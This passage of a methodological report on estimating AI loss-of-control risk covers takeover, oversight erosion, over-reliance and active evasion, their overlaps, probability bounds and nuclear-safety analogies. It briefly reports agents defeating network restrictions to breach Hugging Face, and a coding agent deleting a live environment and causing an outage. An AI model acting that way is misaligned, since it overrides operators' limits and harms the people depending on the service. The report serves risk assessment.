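No category contains another under the definitions in the table, but small changes in wording could alter that. For example, oversight erosion requires that supervisors still be in their jobs. Without that requirement, it would cover any year in which people cannot check, correct or stop the AI systems that run an essential service, and nearly every takeover would also count as oversight erosion. If every takeover did, an expert who gave 10% for takeover and 5% for erosion would be contradicting herself. Under the table's wording, those two answers are consistent.

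One kind of loss of control can also be a frequent cause of another without including every case of it. If nine out of ten takeovers began with oversight erosion, one in ten would still happen without it, and most cases of erosion might never lead to a takeover.

### Sorting futures with a decision tree

A partition assigns every possible future to exactly one category. *TASRA* partitions societal harms from AI using a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology.

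1. Is there a unified group that is mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm belongs to type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it belongs to type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it belongs to type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it belongs to type 4, wilful indifference.
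5. Were they acting for a state? If not, the harm is criminal weaponisation (type 5), and if so, state weaponisation (type 6).

Every harm falls into a category because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell took this principle from fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every possible failure. Nuclear engineers use related trees for reactor accidents. Critch and Russell also point out that covering everything is not enough to make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do that too.

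Their own tree sorts by responsibility, so it helps identify whose behaviour a law should change but does not separate the four notions. It puts the production web in type 1 and the treaty software in type 3, although both are cases of over-reliance.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) has a shorter tree for emergencies, which separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. Loss of control is adversarial when an AI system intentionally undermines human control. It is accidental when it results from overdependence on AI, or from failures among AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. Accidents need something like a circuit breaker, while an adversary needs to be met with escalating measures. But a future can move from one branch to the other, as the production web does in the ending where people go to war with the firms.

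Critch and Tsimerman sort futures in which AI kills nearly everyone into five categories: one without any intent to kill, and four in which states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself intend the killing. They assign a future that fits more than one category to the first that applies, and AI comes last in that order. If a government and its AI system both intended the killing, only the government's category would include it, so the figure for killing by AI would understate how often AI systems would have that intent.

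The same rule works for loss of control. Assessors could ask first whether a takeover occurs, then active evasion, then oversight erosion and then over-reliance, and stop at the first yes. The categories would not overlap, and with "none of these" they would add up to 100%. But suppose over-reliance occurs in 30 of 100 possible futures, and 21 of those also contain at least one of the other three. This rule would count only 9 under over-reliance. A ministry that took 9% to be the likelihood of over-reliance would train too few people to run the grid by hand. Reversing the order would restore the 30 but remove from takeover every future in which a country had first become dependent on AI.

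Assessors could avoid the problem by giving each combination of notions its own category. Four notions have 16 combinations, including the one in which none occurs, and experts would have to estimate the likelihood of each.

### Levels of severity

Apollo Research's scale ranks loss of control by severity. Deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

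Stix and colleagues built the scale from other people's scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight involved engineered pandemics, damage to critical infrastructure, war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. All eight came under Bounded, and none of the 12 came under Deviation.

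The $1.4 billion threshold separates Deviation from Bounded. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, so any boundary below that would have sorted them the same way. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact. The exact figure matters for a forecast because real incidents may well fall between $1.4 billion and $30 billion.

The chart plots each scenario by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It uses the same cost estimate for both, on the grounds that harm that lasts longer usually costs more. It therefore cannot show a scenario that is severe but easy to interrupt, or mild but hard to interrupt. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a scenario of the second kind, in which AI politicians improve the economy for years while their power becomes impossible to reverse. An estimate of economic damage would put this takeover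 at the bottom of both scales until people began to starve.

Readers can take a severity level to mean either "this bad but no worse" or "at least this bad". Suppose the worst event is a Deviation in 60 of 100 possible futures, Bounded in 12 and Strict in 3. Under the first reading, the levels are separate bands with likelihoods of 60%, 12% and 3%, which readers can add. Under the second, the likelihoods are 75%, 15% and 3%. These categories are nested, since every Strict future also counts as at least Bounded, so adding them would count some futures more than once and give a meaningless 93%. The second reading suits a government that wants to know how likely it is to face Bounded loss of control or worse, but a report has to state which reading it uses.

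Severity levels also leave out how people lost control. A pandemic engineered by an escaped AI agent and a collapse of hospitals that could not work without AI might both be rated Bounded, but a government would prevent them in different ways.

### Letting one future carry several labels

Assessors can instead treat the notions as labels and give each future every label that fits. Climate scientists treat drought this way, so one dry year can count as a drought under several definitions. The production web would be labeled as over-reliance and oversight erosion, and also as takeover if governments cannot enforce their orders for a year.

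Labels can also describe other features of a future. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists two distinctions from earlier research. The first separates active from passive loss of control. The second separates decisive loss, such as a quick and open takeover, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until control fails. A future might need both labels from the second pair. For example, in a reply to critics of their work on human survival, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention the possibility that AI systems slowly accumulate power and only then destroy humanity all at once.

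The separate likelihood of a notion is the share of futures that have its label. A decision tree gives a different number, as the 30 and the 9 in the example above show. An assessment that publishes separate likelihoods should therefore use labels, although readers then cannot add its figures and experts have to answer further questions about overlaps. It can still apply severity levels within each label, for example by reporting one likelihood for active evasion that costs at least $1.4 billion and another for active evasion that costs at least $100 billion.

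### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows whether the definitions work on a real case.

The incident was active evasion in the ordinary sense, since the agents defeated their operator's network restrictions. It was not a takeover, because the agents gained no power over any society. It was not over-reliance either, because OpenAI was only testing the agents and could do without them. Whether it was oversight erosion is harder to judge, because one failure of the restrictions in one evaluation does not establish that OpenAI's staff had lasting trouble checking or stopping their systems.

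Under the draft definition, however, the breach does not count even as active evasion, because it lasted only days and the draft requires that an operator still be unable to stop its system after 30 days. This may be too strict for readers who worry about security at AI companies. But without a threshold of this kind, active evasion would already have occurred, and every expert should answer 100% to the question "Will active evasion occur by 2040?"

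Assessors therefore have to raise the threshold or ask about frequency. They might ask how many times in 2030 an AI system will defeat its operator's restrictions and break into another organisation's computers. An expert could answer with a range, such as 5 to 50. The number would probably rise as companies deployed more agents, even if each agent behaved better, so a rate per million hours of agent work would better measure how the agents behave. Both figures depend on companies reporting incidents, so either could rise because more companies had started reporting.

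Another incident should not be counted as active evasion at all, however much damage it caused. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine request to fix a bug. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the environment in which the live service ran, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. The agent disrupted far more than its operators wanted, but it did not try to avoid monitoring or resist shutdown.

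### Futures that fit no category

The four notions leave out the outage, and they may leave out other cases too. A dispute among philosophers shows how such gaps can distort an estimate.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity. They begin with four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make them so. In the alignment story, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

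On this model, humanity dies out only if all four stories fail. The probability of extinction is therefore the probability that the first story fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on through the fourth. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. It is about 66% if each story's chance is 10%, and 0.01% if each story's chance is 90%.

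Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's estimates cover extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They are not estimates of takeover, because they leave out futures in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Many of those futures would be takeovers under the draft definition.

Leonard Dung objects in a published reply that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. Many superhuman AI systems, most of them hostile to human interests, might keep each other in check so that none can destroy humanity. An estimator who overlooks such a route will get a result that is too high. For example, a fifth story with a 50% chance of success after the other four have failed would cut the 6% to about 3%.

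Dung argues that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of, so adding a category for all other survival stories does not help, even though it makes the list complete by definition. Broadening the oversight story to include rival AI systems helps only if the estimator had those rivals in mind when estimating its probability.

He recommends listing both the ways humanity could survive and the ways AI could destroy it. Since either list may omit some possibilities, the first gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction and the second gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

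Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their figure is an upper bound, and they are willing to add rival AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it.

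The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it many times, but nobody has yet seen humanity survive extremely powerful AI systems, so experience gives much less reason to think this list is nearly complete.

For loss of control, by contrast, a missing category makes the overall likelihood too low, because takeover, oversight erosion, over-reliance and active evasion are all ways of losing control. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. A faster and more lasting crash among AI systems might fit none of the four categories, since it could happen without evasion, takeover or long-term dependence, and under supervisors who were competent but too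 slow.

Assessors can look for such gaps by sorting past incidents and published scenarios into the categories before they ask experts for numbers. Those that don't fit, such as the Amazon outage and the flash crash, can go under "none of these". If several of these entries have the same cause, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene, the assessors can define a fifth notion and ask about it directly. They should not ask experts for the likelihood of "none of these", because each expert would imagine a different set of futures.

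## How overlap changes the total

Once an assessment gives four separate likelihoods, readers will want to know how likely it is that at least one of the four kinds of loss of control occurs. In an invented example, experts put the likelihood of a national-scale event by 2040 at 5% for takeover, 20% for oversight erosion, 30% for over-reliance and 15% for active evasion. These add up to 70%, which is too high for the likelihood of at least one occurring if any of them overlap.

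### Correcting for every overlap

For two notions, subtracting their joint probability once is enough. For four, the correction takes more steps, which mathematicians call the inclusion–exclusion formula:

P(at least one) = S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − S₄

S₁ is the sum of the four separate likelihoods. S₂ is the sum of the joint probabilities of all six pairs, S₃ is the same sum for the four groups of three, and S₄ is the probability that all four notions occur. With more events, the formula has more terms, which continue to alternate between subtraction and addition.

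The signs alternate because each subtraction removes too much. A future with three of the notions appears three times in S₁ and three times in S₂, once for each pair, so subtracting S₂ removes it completely and adding S₃ restores it once. A future with all four is counted 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1 time.

The table shows one way in which 100 equally likely futures could divide and still match the four likelihoods.

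| Notions that occur | Futures |
|---|---|
| All four | 2 |
| Takeover, oversight erosion and active evasion | 1 |
| Takeover and active evasion | 2 |
| Oversight erosion, over-reliance and active evasion | 3 |
| Oversight erosion and over-reliance | 10 |
| Oversight erosion and active evasion | 2 |
| Over-reliance and active evasion | 1 |
| Over-reliance only | 14 |
| Active evasion only | 4 |
| Oversight erosion only | 2 |
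| None | 59 |

At least one notion occurs in 41 of these futures, and the formula gives the same result. The notions in the six pairs occur together in 15, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 futures respectively, so S₂ is 39%. S₃ is 12% and S₄ is 2%, so the total is 70% − 39% + 12% − 2% = 41%.

To use the formula, assessors need 11 joint probabilities besides the four separate likelihoods, and few experts could give credible figures for all of them. Stopping early gives only a limit on the total. By the Bonferroni inequalities, the result is never too high after a subtraction or too low after an addition. Here it is 31% after S₂, which is too low, and 43% after S₃, which is too high. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) point out in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* that the same information can give tighter limits.

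### Limits from the separate likelihoods alone

In 1854, the mathematician George Boole asked how likely at least one of several events is when some of their overlaps are unknown. If only the separate likelihoods are known, the answer is a range from the largest of them to their sum, capped at 100%. In the example, the likelihood that at least one notion of loss of control applies is between 30% and 70%.

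The total is at least 30% because at least one notion occurs in every future that contains over-reliance. It is exactly 30% if the other three notions occur only in those futures. The total is at most 70% because adding the four likelihoods counts every future in which a notion occurs, some possibly more than once. It is exactly 70% if no two notions occur together.

Maurice Fréchet later showed that tightening either limit requires more information. An assessor who publishes four separate likelihoods and nothing about overlaps therefore leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between the two limits.

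Nothing in the four figures shows that the notions are independent. If they were, the probability that none occurs would be 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.45, and the likelihood of at least one would be 55%. But the notions probably share causes. If AI progress stalls, all four become less likely, and if companies deploy agents everywhere, all four become more likely. They would then tend to occur in the same futures, which would usually bring the total below 55%. The total could also exceed 55% if one notion makes another less likely, for example if an early case of active evasion frightens governments into banning the agents on which their countries would otherwise have come to rely.

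Checking that each pair of events is independent would not fully justify the 55% either, because events can be independent in pairs without all being independent together. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, derived the highest total possible in that case. It is the sum of the likelihoods minus the product of the largest likelihood and the sum of the others, here 70% − 0.30 × 40% = 58%.

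### Narrowing the range

Assessors can estimate the total better by using what they know about particular overlaps. The table adds three facts one at a time, except that the last row includes only two of them.

| What the assessors know | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the four separate likelihoods | 30% | 70% |
| Also, every takeover involves active evasion | 30% | 65% |
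| Also, oversight erosion and over-reliance occur together with probability 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Also, active evasion and oversight erosion occur together with probability 8% | 35% | 42% |
| The two joint probabilities, but not that every takeover involves evasion | 35% | 47% |

If every takeover involves active evasion, takeover adds nothing to the total, because futures with a takeover already count under evasion. The upper limit drops by 5 percentage points. The lower limit stays at 30%, since every future with evasion might also involve over-reliance.

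Knowing how much oversight erosion overlaps with over-reliance raises the lower limit on the total. Oversight erosion has a likelihood of 20%, and three quarters of that occurs together with over-reliance, so 5% occurs without it. Adding this 5% to the 30% for over-reliance gives a 35% probability that at least one of the two occurs. Active evasion can add between 0 and 15 percentage points.

If evasion and erosion occur together with probability 8%, evasion occurs without erosion with probability 7%. The total stays at 35% if over-reliance also occurs in all of those futures, and rises to 42% if it occurs in none of them. Two joint probabilities and one rule have therefore narrowed the range from 40 points to 7. Even 42% is well below the 55% that independence would give, because both pairs occur together more than twice as often as independent events would (15% and 8%, instead of 6% and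 3%).

The rule about takeover is the weakest of the three facts. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, voters hand power to AI systems that never evade anything. If the assessors take such futures seriously, they have to drop the rule, and takeover may add as many as 5 percentage points that no other notion covers. The range is then 35% to 47%.

### The Hunter–Worsley bound

All the upper limits in the table come from a method that Hunter published in 1976 and Worsley in 1982. It subtracts some, but not all, of the pairwise overlaps from the sum of the separate likelihoods.

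To choose the overlaps, the assessor draws a dot for each notion and a line between each pair, and writes the joint probability on the line. She then picks lines that connect all the dots without forming a loop, so that the numbers on them add up to as much as possible. Mathematicians call such a set of lines a spanning tree. Four dots need three lines. In the example, the best tree runs from takeover to active evasion (5%), from there to oversight erosion (8%) and from there to over-reliance (15%):

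70 − 5 − 8 − 15 = 42

Loops are forbidden because they would remove some futures from the total. Suppose the assessor also knew that over-reliance and active evasion occur together with probability 6%, as in the 100 futures above, and subtracted that too. The result would be 36%, although at least one notion occurs in 41 of those futures. A future with erosion, over-reliance and evasion would have been counted three times and subtracted three times. Without loops, any group of dots has fewer lines between them than there are dots, so every future in which at least one notion occurs is still counted at least once after the subtraction.

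An older bound by Kounias subtracts only the overlaps between one notion and all the others. With the three known overlaps in the example, the lowest total comes from choosing oversight erosion as that notion, which gives 70 − 15 − 8 = 47. The Hunter–Worsley bound is never worse, because it allows trees of any shape, including those Kounias uses. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) applies the Hunter–Worsley bound to the risk of a robot's whole journey, along with a simpler version that links each event only to the next.

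The method also works if experts can give only minimum overlaps, such as "at least 8%". The assessor treats the minimums as exact and enters zero for any pair she knows nothing about. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a 2014 proof by Boros and colleagues that no better upper limit exists if the minimums are all anyone knows about the overlaps.

### When linear programming is needed

The Hunter–Worsley bound gives no lower limit, and a tighter upper limit may exist if the assessors know the exact overlaps of many pairs. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example of four events with likelihoods of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20% and exact overlaps for all six pairs. Subtracting the overlaps in the best tree gives an upper limit of 80%, but the true maximum is 78.4%.

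Theodore Hailperin found a method in 1965 that always gives the best limits. It treats the probability of each of the 16 combinations in which four notions can occur or not occur as an unknown. The unknowns cannot be negative and must add up to 100%. Everything else the assessors know becomes an equation. For example, the eight combinations that include over-reliance must add up to 30%. A computer then finds the highest and lowest possible probabilities that none of the four occurs, using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum under such constraints. Subtracting these two probabilities from 100% gives the lower and upper limits, respectively, for the likelihood of at least one.

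Suppose the assessors know the 6% overlap between over-reliance and active evasion, in addition to the three earlier facts. Oversight erosion occurs in 20 futures out of 100, of which 15 contain over-reliance and 8 contain evasion. Since 15 + 8 is 23, at least 3 must contain both. So at most 3 of the 6 futures with both over-reliance and evasion can lie outside erosion. Evasion occurs without erosion in 7 futures, so at least 4 of those 7 also lack over-reliance. Adding these 4 to the 35 raises the lower limit to 39%, making the range 39% to 42%. The Hunter–Worsley bound alone would not have improved the range, because the new pair closes a loop and its overlap is smaller than the others in that loop.

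The same calculation can show that a set of answers is impossible. If an expert gave 2% for over-reliance and active evasion together, instead of 6%, the program would find no solution, because her other answers imply at least 3%. Checking the answers one pair at a time may miss the mistake. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (Padmanabhan and Natarajan, 2019) gives the example of three events that each have a likelihood of 50%, no two of which ever occur together. Two such events are possible, but three would need 150 futures out of 100.

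Assessors therefore need linear programming when the overlaps they know form a loop, they have figures for groups of three, or they want to combine exact figures with minimums and maximums. Any laptop can solve the problem instantly for four notions. The number of combinations doubles with each additional event. Giving each of the four notions three severity levels would produce 12 events and 4,096 combinations, which is still easy, but 20 events would produce more than a million. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding either limit is NP-hard even when the input contains only single events and pairs, so a fast method for large numbers of events is unlikely to exist.

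Even the best limits do not show which value between them is most likely. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) notes that every value in the range is possible. If the limits are 30% and 70%, for example, the midpoint of 50% is no better supported than 35%.

### Which overlaps to ask about first

Experts' time is limited, so they should be asked first about the overlap between oversight erosion and over-reliance. An overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two likelihoods, so that pair could overlap by as much as 20%, while takeover can't overlap with anything by more than 5%.

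Asking how much oversight erosion and over-reliance overlap will halve the range for the total from 40 points to 20, whatever the overlap is, because the assessors will then know exactly how much oversight erosion adds to over-reliance. An overlap of 15% gives a range of 35% to 55%, and an overlap of 2% gives 48% to 68%. If the assessors had asked first about takeover and active evasion, the range would still have been at least 35 points wide.

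The second question should be about the overlap between active evasion and one of the two larger notions, oversight erosion or over-reliance. With the numbers above, an overlap of 8% with oversight erosion puts the total between 35% and 47%, and an overlap of 6% with over-reliance puts it between 39% and 49%. Asking about both overlaps rather than just one can raise the lower limit but often leaves the upper limit unchanged. Questions about takeover can come last if the only aim is to find the total, but a government may have better reasons to ask how often active evasion leads to takeover.

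The total can also be found without pairs, by starting with the largest notion and adding what each further notion contributes in futures that contain none of the earlier ones. In the 100 futures above, over-reliance contributes 30, oversight erosion without over-reliance adds 5, active evasion without either adds 6, and takeover without any of the three adds none, for a total of exactly 41. This requires three extra probabilities instead of 11. They sort futures as a decision tree does, so they can help find the total but cannot replace the separate likelihoods. It is unclear whether experts can judge such narrowly defined cases.

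### Counting the same damage twice

Overlap can also distort estimates of harm, even if every probability is correct. An event's expected harm is its likelihood multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a country's electricity grid depends on AI agents, and one of them evades its operators' control and causes a blackout. The blackout does far more damage than either the dependence or the evasion would alone. The likelihoods in this table match the 100 futures above, and the damage figures are invented.

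| What occurs | Likelihood | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance without active evasion | 24% | $20 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Active evasion without over-reliance | 9% | $10 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Both | 6% | $100 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Either or both | 39% | | $11.7 billion |

An assessor who reports expected harm for each notion will probably count the whole blackout under both. Over-reliance then has an expected harm of 4.8 + 6.0 = $10.8 billion, and active evasion has 0.9 + 6.0 = $6.9 billion. The sum is $17.7 billion, which is $6 billion too high. An assessor can make this mistake even after calculating the 39% correctly.

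Unlike probabilities, expected harms can be added even if the notions overlap, provided that each dollar of damage is counted only once. If the assessor attributes $60 billion of the blackout's damage to over-reliance and $40 billion to active evasion, the expected harms become $8.4 billion and $3.3 billion, which add up to the correct $11.7 billion. The division is somewhat arbitrary, so it may be more honest to list futures where both notions apply on a separate line.

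Disaster planners face the same problem when a hurricane brings both wind and flooding. If rain coming through a broken roof has already ruined a kitchen, flooding adds no further loss there. NHERI SimCenter, a research centre that makes software for simulating natural hazards, uses a rule from the US government's Hazus model to combine the two losses without double counting. The combined loss must be at least as large as the larger of the two, which resembles Boole's lower limit for probabilities.

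Counting the same damage under both problems can be correct when a government wants to know how much it would save by eliminating each one. In the example, eliminating over-reliance would save the $4.8 billion expected from over-reliance alone, and the 6% of futures with both problems would cost $10 billion each instead of $100 billion. The total saving is $10.2 billion, or 87% of the expected damage. Eliminating active evasion instead would save $5.7 billion, or 49%. These correct percentages add up to 136% because either measure would prevent most of the damage from the same blackouts. But once over-reliance was gone, eliminating active evasion would save only another $1.5 billion in expectation, so a government that spent $10 billion on eliminating over-reliance and $5 billion on eliminating active evasion would pay $15 billion to prevent $11.7 billion of expected harm.

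Epidemiologists estimate what share of a disease would disappear if people were no longer exposed to a given risk, and these shares regularly add up to more than 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites shares of deaths from oesophageal cancer that total 115.8% for five risks: smoking (39.1%), alcohol (31.8%), a diet low in fruit (19.0%), high body mass index (18.6%) and chewing tobacco (7.3%). *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives a total of almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease. A heart attack in a smoker who never exercises counts toward both risks, since either quitting smoking or starting to exercise might have prevented it. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats this overlap as partly an advantage, because several causes offer several opportunities for prevention.

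To find the combined share, epidemiologists often multiply together the shares of deaths not attributed to each risk, then subtract the result from 100%, as they would for independent events. For the five cancer risks, this gives about 75% of deaths. But the total can still be too high if one risk works through another. Fruit protects people partly because it contains fibre, so the effects of low-fruit and low-fibre diets overlap. The *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* study corrects for such links. Estimates for loss of control would need a similar correction, because much of the damage from oversight erosion may come through active evasion that attentive supervisors would have stopped.

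## How nuclear safety avoids counting an accident twice

Nuclear engineers deal with overlap on a much larger scale. A reactor has thousands of pumps, valves and cables, and many combinations of failures can damage its core. Engineers avoid most double counting by using probabilistic risk assessment, which sorts accidents into sequences that exclude one another. Some overlap remains inside each sequence, but engineers can usually ignore it because the failures are rare.

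### Event trees

An assessment starts from the outcome that engineers want to prevent. For power reactors, this is mainly damage to the fuel in the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The engineers then list the events that could start an accident, called initiating events, and estimate how often each one happens. For each initiating event, they draw an event tree that branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence.

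In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, or 1,000 times in a million years. The main cooling system fails after 1% of breaks. In 10% of those cases the backup fails too, and the core overheats. In 10% of these accidents the containment, a thick structure around the reactor, also fails early and lets a large amount of radioactive material escape.

| Main cooling | Backup cooling | Containment | Outcome | Cases per million years |
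|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 990 |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | 9 |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | Core damage | 0.9 |
| Fails | Fails | Fails early | Core damage and large early release | 0.1 |

No accident can follow two of these paths, because a system cannot both work and fail. The paths form a partition, and their numbers add up to 1,000. The engineers add 0.9 and 0.1 to find that a broken pipe leads to core damage once in a million years.

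Engineers can also add the results for different initiating events. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the total core damage frequency is the sum over all sequences that end in core damage. This works as long as each accident has only one initiating event. If an earthquake starts a fire, they have to count the accident under earthquakes or fires, but not both.

Nuclear safety analysts also work with frequencies, meaning the number of accidents to expect per year. Frequencies can be added correctly even if two accidents could happen in the same year. The probability of at least one accident in a year is slightly lower than the frequency, but the difference is negligible for an event that happens once in 10,000 years. The difference is larger for common events. If experts expected 0.7 cases of active evasion by 2040, and cases occurred independently at a steady rate, the probability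 of at least one would be about 50%.

Core damage is the first of three levels of analysis. In a Level 2 assessment, engineers sort the accidents that damage the core into release categories by how much radioactive material escapes and when. In Level 3, they estimate illness and contaminated land, which also depend on the weather, the local population and the evacuation. The NRC describes the output of each level as a conditional input to the next, so a Level 2 probability applies only to accidents that have already damaged the core.

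### Core damage and large early release

American regulators use two main measures of a reactor's risk. Core damage frequency covers every accident that damages the core. Large early release frequency covers only those in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. The second category is part of the first, so the accidents in the last row of the table count under both.

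*An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives the NRC's guideline values for them. The values apply when a company wants to change its plant or operating rules in a way that might add risk. All figures are per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
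| Increase that the NRC will consider without a calculation of the plant's total | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Increase that it will consider only if the total is low enough | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Total that counts as low enough | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Increase that it will not normally consider | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million |

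The NRC treats these boundaries as rough guides because the calculations are too imprecise to decide close cases. But a company has to use both columns. Core damage frequency is a proxy for the risk that someone living nearby will later die of cancer, and large early release frequency is a proxy for the risk that they will die soon after the accident.

A single measure could miss a dangerous change. Suppose a modification to the plant in the example weakens the containment, so that it fails early in 30% of core damage accidents instead of 10%. The large early release frequency would triple, even though the core damage frequency remained once in a million years.

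Adding the two measures would count the worst accidents twice. Dividing one by the other is more useful. In the example, 0.1 divided by 1 gives a 10% probability that the containment fails early if the core is damaged.

Core damage frequency and large early release frequency stop being informative as a pair when the containment is open, as it may be while a reactor is shut down for maintenance. Large early release frequency is then impractical as a guideline, and the NRC allows companies to use a stricter limit on core damage instead, for example 1 in 100,000.

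ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), from two American engineering societies, still pairs Level 1 with large early release frequency. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same levels, with one safety guide for Level 1 and another for Level 2.

### Overlap inside a fault tree

To find the failure probability of each safety system in an event tree, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Unlike the paths of an event tree, these combinations can overlap.

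Suppose a cooling pump can run on a battery or on a generator that feeds it through a cable. The pump loses power if the battery and the generator both fail, or if the battery and the cable both fail. Assume the failures are independent, with probabilities of 0.3 for the battery and 0.5 each for the generator and the cable. Each combination then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the two add up to 0.30. But this sum double-counts the cases in which all three components fail, which have a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The true probability that the pump loses power is therefore 0.30 − 0.075 = 0.225, so the sum is a third too high.

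With more reliable components, the error almost disappears. If the battery fails with probability 0.001 and the generator and cable with probability 0.01 each, the sum is 0.00002 and the true value is 0.0000199, a difference of about half a percent. Engineers therefore often just add the probabilities of the combinations, a method they call the rare-event approximation.

The approximation can be poor even when the total is small. Suppose the battery still fails with probability 0.001, but the generator and the cable each fail half the time. Each combination then has a probability of 0.0005, so the sum is 0.001, which is again a third higher than the true value of 0.00075. The size of the error depends on how likely one combination is once another has occurred. Here, if the battery and the generator have both failed, there is a 50% chance that the cable has failed too.

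Strong earthquakes create this situation. They are rare, but when one strikes, many components are likely to fail. Lim (2021), in *A Simple Approach to Calculate CDF with Non-rare Events*, reports that the usual approximation significantly overestimates core damage frequency in the nuclear industry's earthquake models. Another common formula treats the combinations as independent, which for the unreliable pump gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.28. This is closer to the correct value of 0.225 but still too high, because both combinations include the battery.

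Adding event-tree sequences can also give too high a total for earthquakes. To save computing time, analysts often leave out the probability that a safety system works, since it is normally close to 100%. But if an earthquake disables the main cooling system 40% of the time, the probability of each sequence in which that system works should be multiplied by 0.6. Without that factor, the result is two thirds too high, because the calculation no longer treats the branches of the tree as mutually exclusive.

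When likelihoods for AI reach tens of percent, adding them requires the same caution as it does for earthquakes. In the invented example of 100 futures, the likelihoods of the four notions added up to 70%, but at least one of the four occurred in only 41 futures. An assessor who added them, as the nuclear industry usually does, would overstate the likelihood that at least one occurs by 29 percentage points.

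### When failures share a cause

Adding the probabilities of overlapping accidents overstates the total risk, but multiplying the probabilities of individual failures can understate the risk that they happen together. Safety systems often have two identical generators so that one can fail without harm. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. But the same flood or maintenance error could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 5% of each generator's failures come from such a cause, both fail about 0.06% of the time, or about six times as often.

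It was one of the weak points of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and a government official, Stephen Hanauer, wondered whether anyone should attempt such a study before knowing how to do it.

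After two years of controversy, the NRC asked a group of critics, defenders and newcomers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the use of event trees and fault trees but objected to many of the study's calculations.

Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how often three neighbouring rods would fail together. A single rod failed 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of failures came from a cause that disabled every rod, all three would fail 1 time in a million. The team multiplied the two results and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion.

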